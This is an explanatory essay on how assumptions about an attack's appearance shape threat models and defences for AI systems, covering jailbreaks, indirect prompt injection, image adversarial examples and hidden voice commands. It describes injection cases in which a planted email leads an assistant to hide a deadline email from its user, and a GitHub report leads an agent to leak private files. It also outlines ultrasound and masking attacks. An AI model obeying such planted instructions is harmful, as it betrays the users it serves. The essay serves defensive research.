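# How assumptions about what an attack looks like shape AI threat models and defences

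## What a threat model assumes about how an attack looks

An attack on an AI system is usually an input, such as a picture, a recording or a piece of text, that someone has prepared to make the system fail. The people who build and run these systems have to decide in advance which attacks to prepare for, and they nearly always assume something about what those attacks will look like. They may expect an image with changes too small to see, a prompt that ends in gibberish, or a strange noise from a loudspeaker. These expectations determine which attacks count, what a filter measures and what testers try, so a defence can work as its designers intended and still miss an attack that looks different.

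### The basic terms

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and people use it to judge a defence. The threat model for a phone with a face lock could describe a thief who wants to unlock the phone, knows nothing about its software and can hold anything up to the camera. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) say in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a threat model should also specify the environment, the actions available to the attacker and the defender, and the order in which they act.

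An adversarial example, broadly defined, is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, such as a spam email with deliberate misspellings that a filter lets through. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition, under which the input can look like anything as long as an adversary supplied it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses a narrower definition and adds an assumption about appearance. Its glossary calls an adversarial example "a modified testing sample", which means there has to be an original, and its main text describes such samples as often "imperceptible to humans".

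Safety training makes language models, the systems behind chatbots, refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, for instance by presenting a demand for dangerous instructions as research for a spy novel. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in material an AI system reads while working for its user. For example, a marketing email might contain a line telling the user's AI assistant to mark another email as read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) separate the two by whose intentions the attacker works against. A jailbreaker is the user and works against the developer. Someone who plants an injection works against the user, so, unlike a jailbreaker, they have a reason to keep the user from noticing.

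In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. If a filter rejects garbled text, an adaptive attacker searches only among strings the filter accepts.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to plant instructions that would mislead 13 models. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts, or about 3.2%. The rate depends on which attempts are counted, and the same successes are 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants chose to submit for judging. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable things, which depends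 on the criteria for success, the mix of harmful requests, the conditions the attacker works under and how the testers combine repeated tries. For example, an attacker who can try many times and keep the best result will score higher against the same model than one with a single try.

### Who might notice

Perceptibility is whether a given observer can notice an attack. The observer may be a user, a human reviewer or an automated detector, so "hidden" has no fixed meaning until the observer is specified. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) labels the instruction in a prompt injection as visible or hidden relative to a stated "inspection view", such as a web page as the browser displays it. It uses a separate label for whether a reviewer could understand the instruction once it is shown, which depends on the reviewer's languages and technical background.

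*How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) likewise distinguishes between evading people and evading software in attacks on image classifiers. A person may notice prominent noise in a picture, and a detection algorithm may catch the picture before the classifier processes it. An attack can evade both, only the person, only the algorithm, or neither.

| | An automated detector notices | An automated detector does not notice |
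|---|---|---|
| **A person notices** | A request with a string of gibberish at the end. A reader sees nonsense, and a filter for unlikely text flags it. | An advertisement that a spammer has turned into a picture. The recipient reads it, and an email filter that checks only text finds nothing. |
| **A person does not notice** | An instruction in an HTML comment, a part of a web page's code that browsers do not display. A detector that processes the full code can flag it. | The same comment, with the instruction in an encoding that the AI system can decode and the detector cannot. |

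The filter in the top left cell typically uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. The bottom row combines two of the cases Chang and colleagues discuss. They also caution that a detector may reject an encoded string simply because it looks suspicious, without being able to decode it.

Each cell also holds only for particular observers, since the same attack can be hidden from one and visible to another. A web developer with the page's source code open would see the HTML comment at once, and an email filter that extracts text from pictures would detect the advertisement.

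### What there is to notice

An attack can be detected from the input itself, from a statistical trace, or from the attack's effect. A statistical trace is a measurable oddity that nobody would see by looking. Somebody may notice the effect even if everyone missed the input and its trace.

Whether a detector picks up the trace of an attack depends heavily on what it measures. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) covers attacks on a model that predicts future video frames before it acts. Simple measures of size, such as the largest value in the model's internal representation, separated attacked inputs from clean ones no better than chance, because the attacker had kept the change within a size limit. A measure that used the model's own frame predictions separated them perfectly for the two larger attack sizes. For the smallest attacks, it caught 62% at a setting where it also wrongly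 flagged 5% of clean inputs as attacks (false positives). An attacker who knew about this measure could keep it low, but doing so reduced the damage to the predictions from 0.279 to 0.064 on the paper's scale.

An attack's effects can also be hidden. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, an attack generally counted only if it made the AI system carry out a harmful action and left no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Nothing in the summary looks wrong, so the user has no reason to look further. Most such assistants keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect in practice.

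An attack's effect can also reveal it, even when the input is well hidden. Gilmer and colleagues consider a recording that sounds like an innocent television advertisement to the people in the room but makes a home voice assistant buy something. If the assistant confirms the purchase aloud, the disguise gains the attacker very little.

### What the attacker is free to do

How much an attacker has to hide depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five "action spaces", which differ in whether the attacker has to start from a given input and in what must remain true of the result, usually as judged by a person.

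The strictest assumption is the *indistinguishable perturbation*, where a perturbation is any change to an existing input. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may alter it only in ways that no person could detect. Much research on defending image classifiers has assumed something like this rule. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to obey it, and found no compelling case. Being harder to spot often helps an attacker, but one who can't manage it can usually attack in some other way.

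*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a newer attack that may need imperceptible changes. The attacker slightly alters harmless pictures and posts them online. When other people use the pictures in requests to an AI service, its guard model (a second model that screens requests for unsafe content) wrongly blocks the requests. The paper requires the changes to be imperceptible so that users do not notice the tampering and the pictures keep circulating. Even here, the requirement seems stricter than necessary. The attacker can choose which pictures to alter, and the people who share them have probably never seen the originals, so a picture that merely looks ordinary might work as well.

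A *content-preserving perturbation* also starts from a given input, but the attacker can make any change that preserves the content. For example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares uploads with the official broadcast. The pirate can crop the picture, add a large border or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate these changes as long as they can follow the fight.

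With a *non-suspicious input*, the attacker can produce anything that a person would take to be real, with no original to work from. Suppose a building has banned a group of people. Cameras at the entrance compare every face with a list, and guards who do not know the faces on the list watch for odd behaviour. The group can use any disguise that looks like a real and mostly uncovered face.

A *content-constrained input* must carry a certain kind of content, but the attacker can vary everything else. Spam, for example, can have any wording and layout as long as it delivers the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues also include malware, which only has to run and do its damage, even though human perception may play no part in the attack.

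Finally, an *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief alone with a stolen phone can show its camera a mask, a photograph or a meaningless pattern, since nobody is watching. The guarded entrance also becomes an example when the guards go home. The cameras and the list are the same, but the attackers no longer have to look like anyone.

Jailbreaks mostly belong in this last group. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* why the rule for images does not apply to them. Swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier, because the correct answer changes too, so researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change the original image. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt that a jailbreak must stay close to.

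### One boxing match, several defences

In the pirated match example, the choice among these action spaces affects what the platform's engineers defend against. If they assume an indistinguishable perturbation, they will harden their matching software against faint noise and measure progress by how much noise it withstands. Those tests will not show whether the software can catch a cropped copy. If the engineers assume a content-preserving perturbation, they will test against crops, borders and recordings of television screens. They can also count on the pirate not to distort the picture so much that viewers give up on it.

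A defender who assumes that an attacker's input must look non-suspicious might ask viewers to report anything that looks wrong. This fails whatever the image quality, because the viewers want to watch the pirated fight. A paid reviewer doesn't share that interest and would recognise the fight at a glance, so human review is a sensible defence here, though it would be useless against an invisible change.

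A pirate who is happy to show any paid fight, rather than one in particular, fits the assumption of a content-constrained input. To catch this pirate, the platform could not just compare uploads with a single broadcast. It would need software that recognises paid sport in general, which would probably flag more legitimate sports videos by mistake. The assumption of an unconstrained attacker does not fit piracy at all, because a pirate whose video could show anything would have nothing to offer an audience.

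Engineers who can retrain their software on last week's pirate streams have a much easier task than engineers whose software must withstand every trick from the first day. Gilmer and colleagues say that a paper on defences should state whether the defender can adapt after seeing an attack.

### How an assumption about appearance fails

Attackers sometimes have no need to hide. Researchers who study image classifiers often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. Similarly, no person checks a jailbreak prompt before it reaches the model, so the attacker has no reason to avoid garbled prompts until the developer installs a filter against them.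 This is why Boreiko and colleagues describe perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks.

In other cases the attacker does hide, but from a different observer than the defender expected. Describing attacks as "imperceptible to humans" assumes that the attacker needs to fool a person, but a spammer wants people to read every word and hides from the software. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that placed its instructions in a public problem report. The report looked legitimate, so the user asked an AI agent to deal with it, and the agent then published information from the user's private files. Anyone could have read the instructions, so a defender searching for concealed text would have found none.

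Collections of test attacks can contain the same kind of assumption. Chang and colleagues reviewed nine and found that most concentrate on visible instructions written in plain language. They then produced variants of 40 attacks from one collection. The variants kept to the topic of the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of the agent's work (the amount on an invoice, for example) rather than its choice of actions. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, had resisted all 40 originals with no extra defence, but seven of the 40 variants succeeded against it. The researchers chose this model partly because it had resisted the originals, which accounts for some of the contrast. Still, a developer who tested only the originals would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

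## Images: small pixel changes and visible alterations

For more than a decade, most research on defending image classifiers (programs that assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "ship") has assumed that an attacker makes changes too small to see. The assumption began as an observation about how neural networks fail, reported by researchers who were not trying to secure any system.

### From an observation to a rule

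Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested how little they had to alter a picture before a network gave a different answer. A network receives a picture as a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel's brightness or three per pixel in colour, and in these experiments every number lay between 0 and 1. The researchers picked a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ give that label:

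$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the length of the change, and $m$ is the number of values in the picture. The second condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a picture. An exact solution is usually too hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss, which falls as the network gets closer to answering $l$.

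"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that, for every picture and network tested, the researchers found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a whole set of slightly altered photographs "ostrich". Random noise did much less harm. A classifier still got about half of the handwritten digits right when noise had made them almost unreadable to people, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data.

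These answers are mistakes only if the altered picture still shows what the original showed. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that it does, because tiny changes do not normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this assumption to measure how often a classifier errs on pictures within a fixed distance of the originals. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later explained that the three had intended this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped that its solutions would also work on harder problems.

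Other researchers adopted the measure as a standard rule for attackers. The attacker receives a picture $x$ with true label $y$, drawn at random from the test data, and may submit any altered version $x+\delta$ as long as the change stays within a budget $\varepsilon$. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta), y)$$

where the loss $L$ grows as the classifier moves away from the right answer. Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that causes an error. Under the rule, the attacker has a fixed allowance and does as much damage as possible with it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) defines a threat model as just this pair, a way of measuring changes and a threshold. The pair leaves out what the attacker wants and who might be looking at the picture.

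### How the norms measure a change

The expression $\|\delta\|_p$ is the $l_p$ norm of the change, and $p$ determines how size is measured. The $l_0$ norm counts how many numbers change. The $l_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, and the $l_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The $l_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. The most common budget in research is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $l_\infty$ norm. Image files usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every number by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

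These measures can differ greatly from what people see. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels might be black with a white stripe running from top to bottom. Moving the stripe one pixel to the right turns one column of pixels from white to black and another from black to white, so 192 numbers (three for each of 64 pixels) change by 1.0. Most people would barely notice. Changing every number in the original picture by 8/255 instead produces faint noise, ignoring that black cannot get darker or white brighter.

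| Norm | What it measures | Stripe moved by one pixel | Faint noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | How many numbers change | 192 | 3,072 |
| $l_1$ | Total of all changes | 192 | 96 |
| $l_2$ | Straight-line length | 13.9 | 1.7 |
| $l_\infty$ | Largest single change | 1.0 | 0.031 |

The noise just fits within the $l_\infty$ budget, while the moved stripe is about 32 times the budget. A common $l_2$ budget for images of this size is 0.5, and both changes exceed it. The moved stripe is the smaller change only under the $l_0$ norm.

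An $l_\infty$ budget large enough to allow the moved stripe would have to be 1.0, which would also let the attacker replace the picture with any other picture. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about moving a whole photograph by one pixel, which people find subtle but which is a large change in any $l_p$ norm for most photographs. They also show that pictures at the same $l_2$ distance from an original can look nearly identical to it or obviously damaged.

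### Why researchers kept the rule

Despite this mismatch, the rule is convenient. If small changes don't change the true label, researchers can produce thousands of test images and score the classifier's predictions without asking people to label them. Attack programs can search the permitted changes by following the network's gradient, which indicates how each pixel affects the loss. Laboratories can also compare results if they use the same data, norm and budget.

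Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that a precise threat model makes a claim about a defence falsifiable. If a defence is supposed to withstand $l_2$ changes of up to 1.5, a single successful attack within that limit counts against it. They advise anyone trying to break a defence to stay within its stated threat model. An attack in a different norm may show that the defence has little practical use, but they do not count it as a break. This is fair to the people who built the defence, but it also means that a defence can remain unbroken in the literature while other kinds of attack defeat it easily.

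### Defences with the same limits

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, puts the attacker's problem inside the training process. In outline, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attack each training picture in ten steps. Each step changes the pixel values by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss, then brings any value more than 8/255 from its original back to that limit. The network is then trained to give the altered picture its original label. The ten steps make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary round. Because no pixel value changes by more than 8/255, the training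 includes no examples of a moved stripe or a sticker.

Certified defences prove, for a given picture, that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer. The proof rules out cleverer attacks, but only within its own norm and budget. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) reports on models trained for provable robustness in the $l_\infty$ norm on simple data sets. The $l_\infty$ proofs provided almost no assurance against $l_2$ changes, for which the best available guarantee still allowed an error rate above 99%. Actual $l_2$ attacks failed on many of the pictures, so the models may have been much safer than that guarantee showed.

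Defences against small pixel changes have improved a lot. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. An undefended network classifies 94.78% of ordinary pictures correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 classifies 44.04% of attacked pictures correctly, and the best model by Bartoldson and colleagues classifies 73.71% correctly.

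That model still ranked first in April 2026, about two years after its publication. A rival called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered that to 73.10%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

The order of the leaderboard depends on the budget, which is the size of the permitted change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots each model's accuracy against the budget, and the curves for different models can cross. When the $l_2$ budget changed on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, all ten ranked models moved by at least two places when the $l_\infty$ budget changed. A team that chooses the top-ranked model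 at 8/255 might therefore have chosen another at 12/255, and nothing about real attackers makes either number the better choice.

### Looking for an attacker who follows the rule

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty recent defence papers that used the standard rule. Many were presented as contributions to security, but few discussed a real system at any length. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change, a conclusion based partly on a review of the examples that defence papers had offered.

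The most common example was a subtly altered stop sign, but an attacker could more easily knock the sign over. Signs also blow down in the wind, some junctions are missing signs, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers of self-driving cars have to prepare for all of this, and whatever helps a car cope with a missing sign should also help when its classifier misclassifies a sign.

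Another proposal was a number plate with subtle changes that cause a traffic camera to misread it. A driver who receives a wrong ticket can contest it, and then a person will look at the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would work better for someone who wants to avoid tickets, because human reviewers can't read the plate either. A third example was a cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger amount. The bank will reverse the payment once a teller compares the picture with the transaction, so an old-fashioned forgery that also fools the teller would probably work better.

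In these examples, a person may eventually check the result and would notice a change that fools only the software. If no one ever checks, the attacker has no reason to be subtle.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences often make errors on such pictures more common. The 2018 network by Madry and colleagues misclassifies 12.86% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 5.22% for the undefended network on the same leaderboard. An attacker who can submit any picture would therefore find the defended network easier to fool.

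The current leader misclassifies only 6.32% of images, so the accuracy lost by defending a model appears to have nearly vanished. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) argues that such comparisons make defences look better than they are because undefended classifiers have also improved, with the best reaching 99.5% on CIFAR-10. Across 186 defended models in four benchmark categories, the average shortfall against the best undefended model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, since the shortfall was 3.5 to 17.5 points against undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

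Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about what ordinary errors imply, and explained why in a separate part of the same paper. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, works every time and also works on other models. Small perturbations do well on all three, even if they make up a negligible share of all possible pictures. Goodfellow would weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack based on how often attackers are likely to appear.

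The RobustBench figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Suppose a share $q$ of inputs comes from attackers who follow the standard rule, and an undefended model gets all of those wrong. If $a_0$ is the undefended model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, $a$ is the defended model's, and $r$ is the defended model's accuracy under attack, then the defended model makes fewer errors overall when

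$$q > \frac{a_0-a}{a_0-a+r}$$

For the network by Madry and colleagues, the threshold is about 15%. For the current leader, it is about 1.5% compared with the leaderboard's undefended network, or about 7% compared with an undefended model that scores 99.5%. A service under regular attack could plausibly see such shares. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay within 8/255, which Gilmer and colleagues doubt.

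### The case for a limited test

Defenders of the rule that attacks may make only small $l_p$ changes mostly concede that it is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited" and say that passing such a test does not imply robustness against realistic attackers. They argue that failing is still informative, because a model that cannot withstand these changes will almost certainly fail under a more realistic threat model too. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced the leaderboard, likewise calls robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient".

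This argument works well for a website where people upload image files. Anyone who can crop a photograph or draw on it can also adjust its pixels slightly, so a realistic attacker there can do everything the rule allows and more. The argument is weaker for a camera at a door. Someone standing in front of it cannot set individual pixels, so a model could be fragile in a way that this person cannot practically exploit. Carlini and colleagues note that direct control of the pixels is a common and often unstated assumption.

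Small changes are also worth studying for reasons that have little to do with security. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, whereas a deliberate search may find the failure quickly. Another is to measure how far machine vision differs from human vision. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary photographs and still do no better than random guessing after changes that would not confuse a person. Carlini takes a similar view in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, arguing that nobody is going to attack a system by making it mistake a cat for guacamole, but that being able to do so points to a basic weakness in machine learning models.

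Gilmer and colleagues accept these motives and suggest that researchers should present much of the work as machine learning research, without claiming that it improves security.

### Attacks that people can see

Some of the best-known attacks on image classifiers use plainly visible objects rather than small pixel changes. In 2017, Brown and colleagues printed a colourful sticker that, when placed beside a banana, made a classifier report a toaster. Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on stop signs, and Sharif and colleagues made glasses that caused a face recognition system to mistake the wearer for someone else. These objects work because people do not recognise them as attacks, or because nobody is watching. For example, a driver who notices stickers on a stop sign will probably assume they are vandalism and still stop.

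A sticker changes a small part of the picture by as much as the attacker likes, so it far exceeds an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and can count as small only in the $l_0$ norm. Gilmer and colleagues describe the altered stop signs as "far from subtle". They are also sceptical of the glasses, arguing that an attacker at a guarded entrance would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool the guard as well as the camera.

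Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a defence against small changes helps against visible ones. They used a network by Madry and colleagues that reads handwritten digits and tolerates changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it under the $l_\infty$ rule. Gilmer and colleagues left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone and altered the rest of the background without limit. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They then tried drawing a single line across the picture at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network. Half the time, they needed six attempts or fewer to cause an error.

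No one had claimed that the network could withstand such changes, so by the field's conventions it remained unbroken. The background attack is the more relevant test for a website that blocks prohibited photographs, though, because a person who uploads one needs viewers to recognise what it shows but does not care whether they notice a strange background.

Attacks outside the laboratory look more like visible alterations than faint noise. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that users had posted online after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The pictures included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The users presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning. The stakes were trivial, but spammers and video pirates, who have money at stake, also make large, obvious changes. In a slide presentation, Carlini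 (2021) urged researchers to attack real systems such as content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, and noted that for malware "Lp perturbations don't matter".

### Unrestricted attacks and the people who rate them

Researchers have also developed attacks that don't limit the norm of the change but are still meant to look natural. Some of these unrestricted attacks recolour things that could plausibly be almost any colour, such as a background wall, and leave skin and sky alone. Others use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to change texture or shape in ways that fit the rest of the scene. These changes can be very large in every $l_p$ norm, so neither adversarial training nor a certificate for small changes covers them.

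Without a norm, however, nothing guarantees that people will overlook the change. In *Scooter*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found that many papers on unrestricted attacks had not checked image quality, and that many others had relied on automated measures that predict human judgement poorly. They ran a study with 346 participants and six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they could spot edited pictures. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked photographs, plus six attention checks, on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real".

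All six attacks produced perceptible changes by this test. The researchers tried GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a cheaper substitute for human raters, but it consistently detected only four of the six.

The result shows that an alert person can often tell that something is wrong, which undermines the usual claims about these attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether the attacks would work, because the participants knew that some pictures were modified and had just practised finding them. Someone scrolling through a website has no such warning and sees edited photographs all the time. The participants also rated pictures one at a time, usually without having seen the original, so the study measured whether a picture looks modified. That is closer to whether it is suspicious than to whether people can distinguish it from the original.

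### Small changes that affect people

The standard rule also assumes that a change within the budget does not change the true label. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked pictures and rated their confidence. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 no longer fitted their label. In about 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

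Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify about 90% of all the attacked pictures correctly, assuming no errors on the 7,371 that the model got right. A perfect score on the benchmark would therefore require a model to give answers that people consider wrong. When the researchers removed the 727 pictures, the model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 90% figure is uncertain because it is based on only three raters from a single team, and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to make out even before an attack. But the raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so low resolution does not explain the whole effect.

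The effect probably depends on how good the defence is. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks fool people more easily if the target network has had robust training. An undefended network reacts to patterns that mean nothing to a person. Once training has removed that weakness, an attack has to alter features that people also rely on, such as the outline of a head, so the small change no longer works only on machines.

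In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the opposite error, in which models become too insensitive to changes in an image. They made small alterations that changed a picture's class according to human labellers, and found that defended models, including some with certificates, kept giving the original answer. A benchmark that keeps the label fixed for all changes within the budget would have scored those answers as correct.

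Small perturbations can influence people even when the attacked network was not trained to be robust. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that such perturbations misled people who saw a picture only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and asked people to choose between two altered pictures, for instance which looked more like a cat. People still chose the picture perturbed towards that answer slightly more often than chance.

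These experiments show that an alteration people don't notice can still change how they judge a picture, so calling it "imperceptible" doesn't establish that it has no effect on them. Defenders who rely on human reviewers as a fallback therefore have reason not to treat the reviewers' judgement as wholly independent of the attack, although the effect on people with time to look is far smaller than the effect on an undefended network.

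### Testing beyond one norm

Defenders have responded by widening the tests. Scionis and colleagues evaluate models in the $l_0$, $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_\infty$ norms and across the whole range of budgets. They point out that existing benchmarks do not cover changes concentrated in a few pixels, and that a model may withstand faint noise over the whole picture but be much weaker against these changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacks ten models from the $l_\infty$ leaderboard in the $l_1$ and $l_2$ norms as well. Such tests would expose a model that resists only one kind of small change, but they would still exclude the moved stripe at the usual budgets.

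*RobustBench* lists alternatives to small pixel changes that are closer to human perception, such as shifts and rotations, changes of colour, and changes to a generator's internal representation of the picture. It also scores models on visibly corrupted pictures, such as blurred ones. That score is averaged over types and severities of corruption, so it measures how well a model copes with bad conditions rather than with an attacker looking for its weakest point.

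Gilmer and colleagues suggested a way to test defences against unanticipated attacks. Researchers would assemble families of changes that preserve a picture's content, such as added lines or altered backgrounds, and keep some families out of training. A defence that works only on the families used in training would then score badly on the others. Gilmer and colleagues did not expect this approach to stop an intelligent attacker, because random changes do less damage than changes of the same type chosen to exploit a particular model. But a model that fails on random lines will also fail against someone who chooses where to draw them.

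## Speech: commands that listeners miss

Digital recordings and pictures are both lists of numbers, so researchers who moved from images to speech could measure changes with the same $l_p$ norms. The norms worked even less well for sound, because people can often hear changes as small as those they usually miss in a photograph. Researchers who attacked speech recognition systems (programs that turn speech into text) therefore looked for other ways to keep listeners from noticing their attacks.

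Much of this research treats the listener as the last safeguard. If a sound triggers a command on a phone or smart speaker, a person nearby who recognises it as a command can stop the device, or at least undo what it did. Researchers call commands that the listener misses "hidden", "inaudible" or "imperceptible", but these words cover at least four different situations.

### Four kinds of hidden command

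In 2016, Carlini, Mishra and others distorted spoken commands until most people could no longer make out the words, though a speech recognition system still transcribed them correctly. People could hear these "hidden voice commands" but were likely to mistake them for noise.

Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, made such attacks faster and more general. Before transcribing a recording, most systems summarise how strong each frequency is in each short stretch of sound. Recordings that sound very different can have nearly the same summary, so the researchers garbled commands in ways that barely changed the summary. They found versions that worked on all 12 systems they tested, seven of them commercial.

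They relied on published findings about hearing instead of running a listening test, arguing that online listeners differ too much in age, first language, hearing and equipment for a small study to be reliable. Those findings make it plausible that the garbled commands are hard to understand, but can't show how many people would still catch a phrase as short as "open the door", or how many would go and find out what the noise was.

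DolphinAttack, which Zhang, Yan and others published in 2017, used ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear. It works because a microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, describe the output as

$$y = a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + a_3 x^3 + \cdots$$

where $x$ is the sound that reaches the microphone and $y$ is the resulting signal. The squared term creates new frequencies, including the differences between those in the original sound. For example, tones at 25,000 and 26,000 hertz leave a faint trace at 1,000 hertz, which is well within the range of speech. A command can therefore appear inside the microphone when nobody in the room heard one. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, point out a practical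 drawback: the attacker has to tailor the signal to a specific microphone.

In 2018, Carlini and Wagner added quiet noise to an ordinary recording to make a speech recognition system transcribe it as any sentence they chose. They limited how much any single audio sample could change, as the $l_\infty$ budget does for pixel values in images. People still hear the original speech, and the attack depends on them not noticing the noise or not caring about it.

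Schönherr and colleagues also added noise to ordinary recordings, but placed it where louder parts would cover it. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues did the same against a different type of system.

### How masking works

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. MP3 compression makes files smaller partly by discarding the parts of the music that other parts would mask. Schönherr and colleagues used the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to add sound where a listener would miss it.

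Qin and colleagues calculate what a listener would miss as follows. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measure how loud each frequency is in each window. They then pick out the "maskers", which are frequencies that are louder than their neighbours and loud enough to hear in silence. Each masker raises the threshold of hearing around it, and the effect weakens with distance in frequency. Combining these effects with the threshold in silence gives a limit $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$. If the added noise has level $p_\delta(k)$ at that frequency, the attack's penalty for being audible in that window is

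$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max\{p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

where $K$ is the number of frequencies. Noise below the limit costs nothing, however much of it there is.

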